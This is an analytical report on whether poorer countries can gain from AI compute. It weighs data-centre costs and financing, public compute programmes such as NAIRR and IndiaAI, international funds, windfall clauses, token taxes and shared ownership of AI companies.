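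The narrow range of production costs is the firmer result, because it follows from the price of chips. Distrust has no market price, and some other inputs are rough. Lokshin compiled electricity prices for about 20 countries by hand and scored the quality of national power grids himself, as he documents in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026).

Actual investment fits the model fairly well. Kyrgyzstan would be the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres, enough for at most 5,000 chips at 1,000 watts each, and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average.

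Distrust may not be the whole explanation, since Kyrgyzstan is also landlocked and has a small market. Another World Bank study, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, by De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, concludes that energy, connections, skills and low regulatory risk together determine where data centres go.

### The cost of borrowing

Poorer countries pay more to borrow, which matters a great deal when most of the cost is a chip that somebody has to buy in advance. Suppose two operators each borrow $30,000 for an AI chip and repay the loan in five equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is

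$30,000 × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5),

where r is the interest rate.

| Interest rate | Yearly instalment | Cost per hour if the chip never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $7,514 | $0.86 |
| 18% | $9,593 | $1.10 |

The second operator pays about $0.24 more per hour. Lokshin puts the extra cost at about $0.29 for a gap of ten percentage points in the cost of capital, which is the average return a company owes its lenders and shareholders. The example would match his figure if customers rented the chip for only 82% of the hours, or if the operator also had to borrow about $6,600 for the server and building.

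The $0.29 is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. Even the $0.24 in the example adds 28% to the hardware cost, more than the entire 12–20% range in production costs. Electricity for a chip that draws 1,000 watts would have to be 24 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than a competitor's to offset that $0.24. American industry paid about 8 cents in 2024, so even free electricity would not make up the difference.

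The comparison assumes that both loans are in dollars. If the 18% loan is in a currency that loses value every year, part of the extra interest only compensates the lender for that loss.

A hyperscaler that builds in a poorer country raises money at its own rates and avoids most of the extra financing cost, so cheap finance tends to come with foreign ownership. Development banks can narrow the difference in financing costs by lending or by guaranteeing investors against political risk. In the World Bank's *Data Infrastructure for AI* (2026), a director of Vantage Data Centers credits such support with helping to deliver a project in Johor, Malaysia. But Vantage is an American company and Malaysia is a middle-income country, so this example is weak evidence of what a local company in Kyrgyzstan could borrow.

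### Why speed matters more for now

Small cost differences matter most when sellers compete on price, which they hardly do in 2026. A B200 chip rented for about $5 an hour in March, so an extra $0.29 an hour in costs would take less than 6% of the rental income. In a shortage, owners care more about how soon they can start selling.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in ten countries. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost an American project about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, and that doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They stress that much of the relevant information is private and that their exact figures are uncertain.

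India, the only lower-income country of the ten, ranked fifth, and would rank second if its projects took a year less. Building there can be very slow. The operator Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt centre in Mumbai after buying the land, while OpenAI took 13 months to switch on the first phase of its centre in Abilene, Texas.

Typical projects in the ten countries take between 22 and 42 months, so one that starts now would open between late 2028 and mid-2030. By then, new chip factories may have eased the shortage and pushed rents down towards cost. A local operator in a poorer country could therefore earn lower rents than today's while still paying high interest.

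### Where companies are building

*Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies announced more than $320 billion of foreign investment in data centres in 2025. Emerging and developing economies accounted for about 40% of the projects but a smaller share of the money. From 2016 to September 2025, Africa attracted $33 billion, about 4% of the announced total, and about $8 billion of that came from African companies.

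The table shows how far the main projects had got by mid-2026. Some of them may never open.

| Country | Main projects | Funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud centres | $10.4 billion | Amazon's cloud region has opened, with spending planned to 2038 |
| India | Google, Microsoft and Amazon | $45 billion | Companies plan to spend most of it by 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, and a separate Microsoft expansion | Several billion dollars for Stargate, $15.2 billion from Microsoft | Stargate's first phase is 1 gigawatt of a planned 5 |
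| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt's 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom | $5 billion | In development |
| Armenia | Firebird, 50,000 chips | $4 billion | Under way |
| Kenya | Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 | $1 billion | Announced in 2024 |
| Argentina | OpenAI and Sur Energy, up to 500 megawatts | Up to $25 billion | Letter of intent |

Armenia has about 3 million people. Even if each of Firebird's chips only matched an H100, the country would have about 17 chips per 1,000 people, roughly 30 times the average outside the United States and China. Armenia shows that a small middle-income country can attract a large project, although most of the chips may serve foreign customers.

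The Gulf states are rich and can pay for data centres themselves, so they are a poor guide to what Kenya could do. They also face a different risk, war. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million, after war broke out between the United States and Iran. In their model, the Emirates rank first but would fall to sixth in a long war.

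Some poorer countries attract investors with subsidies. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had just over 4,700 server racks between them in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Since then Uzbekistan, which offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity, has attracted investment commitments of more than €4.6 billion from DataVolt and $3.5 billion from a Chinese company. Kyrgyzstan has one Chinese project.

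### What a host gains

Data centres create few permanent jobs. CloudHQ's planned $4.8 billion campus in Mexico would employ 7,200 people during construction and 900 afterwards, or one permanent job for every $5.3 million. Google's $15 billion project in India is forecast to create 188,000 jobs, or one for every $80,000. Such forecasts usually include jobs at suppliers and customers, which are much harder to verify than jobs at the data centre itself.

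Data centres employ few people, so taxes on them can be worth more to a host government than the jobs. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, expected nearly $900 million in tax revenue from them in the 2025 fiscal year. But India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and a government that waives these taxes gives up much of what it could gain from hosting.

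Hosting does not give residents priority access to the chips either. The owner can sell the capacity to anyone, so a Kenyan university gets priority only if the government puts it in the contract. Governments can offer faster permits in return. Opening a 100-megawatt centre a year earlier is worth roughly $550 million to its owner, so a government that speeds up permits that much could ask for computing time or extra tax without scaring the owner away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to compete by speeding up approvals rather than by offering subsidies, which have to be very large to make much difference.

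A country that hosts a data centre also gains some legal authority over it. Kenya's courts and inspectors, for example, have jurisdiction over a building in Nairobi but not one in Virginia. That authority is incomplete, because American companies account for nearly half of large data-centre investment outside the United States and remain subject to American law.

According to *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the *World Development Report 2026*, governments also gain bargaining power once a company has invested, because it can no longer easily leave. A government can then raise taxes or demand that the company store data locally. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, and companies that expect it may invest less. The government's advantage is probably weaker with data centres than with mines or dams. Chips are most of the cost, and owners replace them every three to six years,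 so a company that dislikes its new terms can choose not to buy the next generation of chips.

### What a host risks

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. If Microsoft and G42's campus in Kenya ever reaches its planned gigawatt, it will use about as much electricity as 16.5 million people do at the African average. In 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast that all of Africa's data centres would use only about 3 TWh in 2030. Either that forecast is far too low or the campus will remain far below a gigawatt for years.

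Aykut and colleagues warn that such demand could cause power cuts and higher prices where grids are already weak. It could also help, because a large customer that signs a long contract makes solar farms, wind farms and power lines easier to finance. The outcome depends on whether new supply arrives before the data centre does. In rich countries, developers tired of waiting for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that these plants may keep running long after the connection arrives. The same could happen in poorer countries. In Johor, the fastest-growing hub in Southeast Asia, residents already object to the pace of building.

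Subsidies shift more of the risk to the public. If one government offers a tax holiday, its neighbours feel pressure to offer a longer one, and most of the benefit goes to the companies. Public contracts also create openings for corruption. Investigators in Indonesia found that officials had rigged the tender for a national data centre, costing the state about 141 billion rupiah (less than $10 million).

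Whoever owns the chips also bears the risk that they become outdated. At the usual rate of progress, a rival can buy four times as much computing power for the same money by the time a five-year loan ends. A foreign owner would take that loss itself, but a state-owned company would pass it on to taxpayers.

### Public debt and the case for building anyway

In November 2026 the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warned that many governments already have too much debt to pay for expensive AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the policies' full cost poorly. Tax holidays and loan guarantees are easy to overlook because they seldom appear in budgets as spending. Instead of such policies, the think tank advises governments to improve governance and help businesses use AI. The credit-rating agency Moody's has also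 warned that governments may have to manage the spending and debt before any gains from AI arrive (Bove 2026, *Before AI gains materialize*).

A government that borrowed at 18% to buy 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would owe about $96 million a year for five years, before paying for buildings, power or staff. The same money would buy a basic AI assistant for 10.7 million people at $9 per person a year. The chips would be better value only if they served more people than that or did something a foreign service could not.

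The case for building anyway rests mainly on the second possibility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a country relying on cheap remote access only swaps dependence on hardware for dependence on a platform. Some governments may reasonably pay extra to keep courts, tax records or military work on machines they control.

A local data centre could also train a local model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model about the size of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model. It compares Nvidia's H100 chip with the older A100, and 90-day training runs with 150-day runs, and concludes that both countries could afford to train a usable model. Spreading the same work over 150 days instead of 90 requires 40% fewer chips of the same kind. Older chips use more electricity for each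 calculation, and the finished model would be behind the frontier, but these drawbacks may be acceptable to a country that wants a good model in its own languages.

Lokshin's results are also less discouraging for data centres that serve their own country. Domestic users are close by, and many would trust a local host more than a foreign one, so distance and trust, which make exports uncompetitive, could favour local data centres. But borrowing would still be expensive, and finding enough customers would still be a problem. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), lower-middle-income countries bought about 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost none. If a chip financed at 18% is idle half the time, its hardware costs about $2.19 per useful hour instead of $1.10.

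*AI's Political Impact* adds that countries that build separately lose economies of scale and still depend on foreign chips and software. Brazil, Mexico and India probably have enough users to keep a large data centre busy. Kyrgyzstan, with about 7 million people, probably does not, but a few racks for government records and a Kyrgyz-language model would cost far less and could run on the country's own cheap power.

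## What can publicly funded and shared compute achieve?

Commercial data centres need customers who can pay, and many poorer countries have too few of them. A government can fund computing that private investors would not, then give it away or sell it below cost. If this public compute could make up the difference, the fourth step of the argument, that no transfer or public programme can do so, would be false.

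### Who pays and who may apply

The US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to taxpayer-funded supercomputers run by universities, and to services contributed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Researchers pay nothing, according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, UCR Research Computing's guide for university staff.

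Teams have to apply to use NAIRR Pilot resources, through a process described in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026). A team sends a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of how much computing it needs. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes granting less computing than requested. Teams hear within three months, then have a year to use their time and must make the results openly available. A simpler application, which takes about two weeks, gives newcomers up to three months on one machine.

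Every NAIRR user must work through an organisation physically based in the United States. A Kenyan university, for example, cannot apply, so NAIRR mostly narrows gaps within one rich country. Other countries can still gain from its open results.

Public programmes also need to account for differences between chips, because an hour on a new chip provides more computation than an hour on an old one. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) counts time in a reference unit, so faster chips use up an allocation sooner. It also scores applications, and applicants may get less than they asked for.

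India instead subsidises the price of compute. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.2 billion over five years, a little under half of it for compute. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for start-ups, universities and public bodies. By early 2026 the pool had more than 38,000 chips, at an average price of less than a dollar an hour. That is far below the $5 an hour that a B200 cost in March 2026, though the Indian pool includes older and weaker chips.

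The European Union (EU) and national governments share the cost of supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and smaller companies use the machines. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects updated in August 2026, lists one planned for Santiago de Compostela in Spain, which has a budget of $97 million and will specialise in health and farming. The European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission expects private investors to pay for much of the construction.

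Researchers can use these programmes for training, fine-tuning or inference, and much of this work needs little compute. In one of Dahan's examples, 150 students each need half of an A100, a chip from 2020, for 20 hours. One A100 could do the whole class's work in about two months.

Few programmes pay for the inference that a clinic or a school would need every day. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends a strategy for public-interest compute that covers inference as well as development and fine-tuning. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, points out in the foreword that an open licence doesn't make a model accessible to people who lack the compute to run it.

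### Public machines beside a company's fleet

The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 2.1 million each on average. The table compares that average with some public machines. Some of its figures are H100-equivalents and others are chip counts, so only the large differences matter.

| Fleet | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
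| Average American hyperscaler | 2.1 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents | About 300,000 H100-equivalents | Operating |
| One European gigafactory | About 100,000 newer chips | Plan announced in 2025 |
| IndiaAI pool | More than 38,000 chips of several types | Early 2026 |
| JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 chips comparable to the H100 | Operating |
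| Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud | More than 4,000 newer chips | Operating |
| NAIRR's federally funded chips of the H100 generation | 1,360 | January 2026 |

The average hyperscaler has about 1,500 times as many H100-equivalents as NAIRR has H100-generation chips. NAIRR also has about 900 A100s and a larger number of weaker chips, but including them would not change the comparison much.

If a developer trained a frontier model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, NAIRR's 1,360 chips would need 18 years to do the same work. JUPITER would need about a year, during which European scientists could not use it for anything else. Either way, the finished model would be behind the frontier.

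Donations from companies change this only slightly. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave NAIRR one million hours on H100s. That is enough to run about 114 chips for a year, or Colossus 1 for a little over three hours.

The gigafactories would be a more serious attempt, but if each of their chips were as powerful as four H100s, all five sites together would have only as much compute as the average hyperscaler already owned at the end of 2025.

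Most governments are spending far less. CNAS found that the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed government-backed AI investment, and that Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures overstate actual spending because they combine announced plans with money already spent.

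### What a small public fleet can do

A country can train a useful model with fewer chips than frontier AI developers have. In South Korea, a group led by the phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, under a government programme. Training used 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, and anyone may now download the model.

That is between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours, which even at $5 an hour would cost $9–13.5 million, not counting failed experiments, data or salaries. NAIRR's newest chips could do four to six training runs of this size a year if they were used for nothing else. However, SK Telecom bought its own chips, and South Korea has many engineers who know how to use them, so this is weak evidence of what a poorer country could do with the same hardware.

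In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train models below the frontier from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Many other countries fine-tune open models on local data. India's programme gave Sarvam AI about as much computing for its Indian-language models as all of NAIRR's H100-generation chips could provide in a year and a half.

Some poorer countries can use public computers abroad. Crane AI Labs, an African language technology company, used Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, to process the Ugandan language Luganda, according to *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* by the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP describes Crane as the first African language company to run a model on a European supercomputer. Uganda did not have to build a power station or data centre for this, but access depends on European goodwill.

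Publicly funded and shared compute can also support health and farming tools, because these usually need fine-tuning rather than frontier training. The NAIRR pilot's first 35 projects in 2024 included work on medical diagnosis (Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 2024). By September 2026 the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). These counts of people served give little evidence of what the research achieved.

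The broadest evidence on results comes from *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), which examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. The study used language models to identify each paper's funders and whether it only mentioned an AI model, used one unchanged, or extended one by fine-tuning it or building on it. It then compared papers from the same fields and years.

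Papers whose authors received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to extend models and to work with open-weight ones. Papers whose authors received cloud credits from companies were more likely to rely on closed models, but did not use AI more overall. Among papers from the Global South that engaged with AI models, the share that relied on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4% to 10%.

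This supports the idea that giving researchers machines produces more independent work than giving them credits, but it doesn't prove it, because researchers who already plan to modify a model may be more likely to apply for supercomputer time. Trišović and Sivaloganathan could not identify any funding for nearly half the papers. They call the premise behind public compute, that it can widen participation without leaving researchers dependent on companies, "largely untested".

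Public compute may also give a government some bargaining power with foreign suppliers, because the government can run open models on its own machines. UNDP is preparing pilots in five countries with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation, to test public services that don't rely only on American cloud companies. *UN agency looks beyond Big Tech for AI* (Sabin, 2026) describes a possible project that would analyse, under government control, medical scans from about 200,000 patients.

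This independence has limits. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre only moves a country's dependence to a different part of American technology. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, since Nvidia cannot easily switch off a chip it has sold, while a cloud company can close an account in minutes. But a country would still need an American licence, or at least American goodwill, to get the next generation of chips.

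### International plans and the money behind them

Africa clearly needs shared compute. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* reports that developers in a G7 country may wait 30 minutes between versions of a model, while those in an African country may wait up to six days, nearly 300 times as long.

Several plans would help, but most of the large sums attached to them are targets:

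| Plan | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| Global fund on AI, proposed by the UN Secretary-General | About $3 billion | Target for voluntary contributions |
| AI 10 Billion, from the African Development Bank and UNDP | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Target for public and private investment |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion, within a wider $50 billion | Proposal by a former head of the African Development Bank |
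| African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town | About $4.2 million | Grant for equipment |

The UN fund would support skills and data as well as computing. It grew out of a 2024 recommendation by a UN advisory body.

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched AI 10 Billion in February 2026. At the time, the African Development Bank (2026) said the initiative would create 40 million jobs. By October, UNDP (2026) was saying the initiative could contribute to 25 million. Neither figure comes with a public calculation that readers could check.

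UNDP describes the funding plan as "orchestrating USD 1 billion a year", which means persuading governments, development banks and investors to put their own money into projects. The partners will analyse each country's needs, prepare projects for funding and bring investors together, starting with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The projects include spoken advice for farmers and tools for clinics. Compute would get only part of the money, which must also cover energy, data and skills. If the full billion arrived every year, it would come to about 70 cents a year for each African. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay up to USD 15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of a neighbouring data centre.

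The $10 billion frontier fund is at an even earlier stage. Akinwumi Adesina proposed it in November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). UNDP has also signed a partnership with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and the agreement makes access to compute a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Phone operators could be useful hosts for compute because they already own buildings, power supplies and cables across the continent, but a partnership agreement does not itself provide any chips.

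Cape Town's $4.2 million grant is the smallest of these sums and the most certain. CNAS reports that the university plans to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more African institutions by the third. At $30,000 a chip, the grant would buy at most 140 chips, with nothing left for servers, storage or staff. If all 300 users worked at once, each would have less than half a chip. Many of them may still have much better access to compute than they do now.

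### One large facility for many countries

Countries could share one big facility instead of each building a small one. EuroHPC already does this within Europe. Some researchers have proposed going further with a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes.

The 193 UN member states cannot all have a frontier-sized stock of chips, but they could share one facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each country could use all of it for just under two days a year or, more sensibly, a small part of it all year. A shared facility would also sit idle less than 193 small ones, because quiet periods in one country could coincide with heavy use in another.

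Cost is a harder problem. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about the forecast cost of one frontier training run in 2027. A CERN for frontier AI would therefore need a far larger annual budget than governments have ever given CERN.

Its members would also have to agree on who gets the machines and whether to publish the models. The host country's government could cut the others off, and the United States could refuse licences for the chips. A modest facility for fine-tuning and research would avoid some of these disputes, because no member would gain a strategic advantage by controlling it.

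### Who ends up using the machines

Public programmes can reproduce the inequality they are meant to reduce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading American research universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. In 2024, a typical academic AI researcher could use only about four chips at once, and 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing.

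Applying for free compute still takes time. Allen and Taufer describe how richer universities can pay staff to help write proposals and give researchers time away from teaching. Researchers at these universities then win more awards, which strengthen their next applications. A lecturer in Lilongwe with a heavy teaching load would probably be at a greater disadvantage than one in Wyoming. Programmes can reduce this disadvantage with short forms, quick decisions and places reserved for newcomers. NAIRR's two-week applications are a step in that direction.

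Companies can also gain influence by giving academics access to AI. *After the Award* (2026), a study of how researchers get access to frontier models, lists fifteen programmes that provide such access, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon run ten of them.

Donors can also stop giving. In January 2026, Dahan listed the NAIRR offers from Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud services as "on pause", while the government's own machines kept running.

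The donations can be large by the standards of public research. National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from technology firms, plans to donate $100 million of computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, according to International Business Times' *Trump's AI Science Push Gets $100 Million Boost* (2026). Such gifts may do a lot of good, but they also get scientists used to the donors' products. Governments can limit this by attaching conditions. NSF announced that it put $75 million and Nvidia put $77 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. Researchers in any country should be able to use those models.

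### Idle machines and old chips

Governments sometimes buy computing hardware before anyone is ready to use it. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the capacity in new computing centres was idle, after local governments and investors rushed to build them. A country with few AI engineers could easily make the same mistake.

Lesotho, the first country to apply a UN blueprint for national AI strategies, has begun the first phase of a national compute plan by working out what it needs before it builds (Whitehead, 2026, *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint*). Sharing compute can also help. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a Tunisian incubator that shared one Nvidia system among eight start-ups, which then attracted new investors. It argues that such machines bring benefits when governments also train people and combine demand from many users. One successful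 incubator is weak evidence, though, because people rarely publicise shared machines that brought no benefit.

Chips also age quickly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the early NAIRR pilot had about 29,000 GPUs, most of them old, with the combined computing power of about 5,000 H100s. Most of the GPUs were probably in Summit, a 2018 supercomputer that the Department of Energy shut down in late 2024.

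But old chips remain useful for smaller jobs. In January 2026, NAIRR still offered 472 of Nvidia's V100 chips, released in 2017, which are adequate for teaching and for many small scientific models. Rapid ageing is therefore a strong objection to buying chips to compete at the frontier, but a much weaker one to buying them for universities. Renting time on chips, as India does, leaves the risk of ageing with the cloud companies.

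Public funding for compute can end before the chips wear out. The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), before NSF began to make it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate it. Yet the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by 54.7%, as Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports. Congress rejected a similar proposal the year before and cut the agency's funding by only 3%, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. A poorer country that relies on donors faces the same danger, and its own legislature cannot reverse their cuts.

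### What else the money could buy

The Cape Town grant of $4.2 million could pay for quite different things:

| Use of $4.2 million | People it would reach |
|---|---|
| Shared AI machines at African universities | About 300 researchers |
| A basic AI assistant at $9 a year | About 470,000 people for one year |
| Electricity connections at $180 per person | About 23,000 people |

Publicly funded and shared machines look like poor value when judged by their number of direct users. The World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2026) sets a goal of reaching a billion people through digital access and services by 2030, consistent with the bank's view that connections, devices and skills should come first. That order seems right for most people in low-income countries.

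However, the number of direct users is a poor measure of the value of research. If one team of those 300 researchers built a speech model that worked well in Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, millions of people could use it through a cheap phone. An assistant that doesn't understand its users' language is worth much less than $9 to them, and companies have little reason to pay for the improvement. A small amount of public compute, together with local data and people who know how to use both, could make the spending on phones and subscriptions more valuable.

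This reasoning supports a few shared machines, used intensively, rather than a national supercomputer in every country. It also depends on the researchers finishing something others can use. FAIR Forward (2026), a German-backed programme that worked on open AI in Africa and Asia from 2019 to 2026, has published its datasets, models and guides so that other countries can adapt them. A compute programme that did the same could benefit far more people than those who used its machines.

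## Could money or access be shared instead of compute?

Most poorer countries will not have many AI chips soon, whether they buy them or share them. Their people could still gain if the companies that own compute gave away part of their income, or let people use their models free or cheaply. Money and access are easier to divide than chips. A country can receive money even if it lacks the electricity to run data centres, and a data centre in Virginia can serve users in every country at once.

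### A promise to give away very large profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if these become enormous. The share would depend on how large the profits are relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
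|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, as with income tax. If a company's profits are p% of gross world product, and p is between 1 and 10, its yearly payment as a percentage of gross world product is

0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1).

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would pay 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. In one example, set in 2060, a company that earns $5 trillion while the world produces $268 trillion owes $488 billion, in 2010 dollars.

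The schedule would raise very little today. Suppose a company makes a $200 billion profit in a year when the world produces $120 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $80 billion, or $800 million, which is 0.4% of its profits. Nvidia, with a gross profit of about $61 billion in one quarter, is probably near this range. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in a longer report also called *The Windfall Clause*, found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of gross world product. The clause is insurance against an extreme future, so poorer countries could not rely on it for income now.

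A company might sign the clause because it costs little while the windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated its cost at about $650 million in today's terms, assuming a 1% chance of the 2060 profits and discounting future payments at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to share options, which cost a company little when it grants them and may be worth billions later. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to be legal because American courts usually let directors make gifts that could benefit the company.

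This argument gets weaker as AI companies succeed. With a 10% chance of the same profits, the cost rises to $6.5 billion, and it rises further if the profits could come before 2060. No leading developer appears to have signed.

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which studies ways to share AI wealth, doubts that the original design would work. In *The Missing Institution*, she points out that companies can shift profits, hide them or reinvest them to stay below a threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that evasion is a danger and that taxes might be better overall. They think the clause's main advantage is that a contract can send money abroad, while a tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it.

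They leave open how to divide the money. If each of the 193 UN member states got an equal share of the $488 billion, Tuvalu would receive about $250,000 per person and India less than $2. Dividing it equally among everyone alive today would give each person about $59.

### A tax where people use AI

Governments can also tax AI companies' sales without waiting for a donation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the tokens that a provider bills to its customers. At a rate of 10%, tokens that cost $1 would bring in $0.10. The money goes to the country where the customer is, so Kenya could tax the answers that a model in Virginia gives to Kenyans. A country's income from the tax would be

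tax rate × tokens billed in the country × price per token.

A 10% tax on a $9-a-year assistant would raise $9 million a year if ten million people used it. Users would probably pay much of that. Irwin and colleagues concede that companies may pass the tax on and that higher prices could push out people who can barely afford AI.

Businesses spend far more on AI than people with a basic assistant do, but Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm in São Paulo, for example, would pay no token tax on its foreign AI agent. The tax also would not help countries that lose exports to AI. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, it uses the tokens in the United States, so any tax on them would go to the American government.

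Collecting the tax would also be hard. Companies could report too few tokens or claim to have used a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts from outside. If that failed, tax officers would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and inspectors would look inside the model only as a last resort. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems. A business that runs an open model on its own machines would avoid the tax entirely unless governments tracked advanced chips. The standard amounts would also have to differ by language, or people writing in Amharic would pay more tax than people writing the same thing in English.

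The United States could also retaliate. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, it threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. A small African country acting alone would have little protection.

Token taxes may also raise less over time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which machines need instructions from either people or AI. Software is easy to copy, so AI's instructions become abundant, and income goes to whatever remains scarce. While people still do some essential tasks, income goes to human work and machines. Once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. In both cases AI software's share of income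 eventually shrinks towards zero, and so does the tax on it. The paper leaves the structure of the market open, however, and this conclusion could be wrong if a few companies kept a monopoly on the best models and held prices up.

The country with the most AI income to tax is the United States, where politicians want to spend the money at home. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a proposal in the House of Representatives to charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create American jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with part of the companies' shares going to Americans. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists many more options for American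 local, state and federal governments. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI tax revenue generally reaches the intended people only if lawmakers earmark it for them, so sharing it globally would require American lawmakers to earmark money for people who cannot vote for them.

### Shares in the companies

Yelizarova prefers ownership to a promise of profits, because shareholders have a legal claim on a company's future value, which is harder to evade than a promise. She proposes a global fund that would hold shares and pay everyone a regular dividend, starting with the poorest communities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, has been designing a similar fund that would belong to all of humanity.

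Growiec and colleagues also think that spreading ownership of capital would last longer than taxing tokens, because a shareholder's income rises with the value of the machines. They add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became oligarchs.

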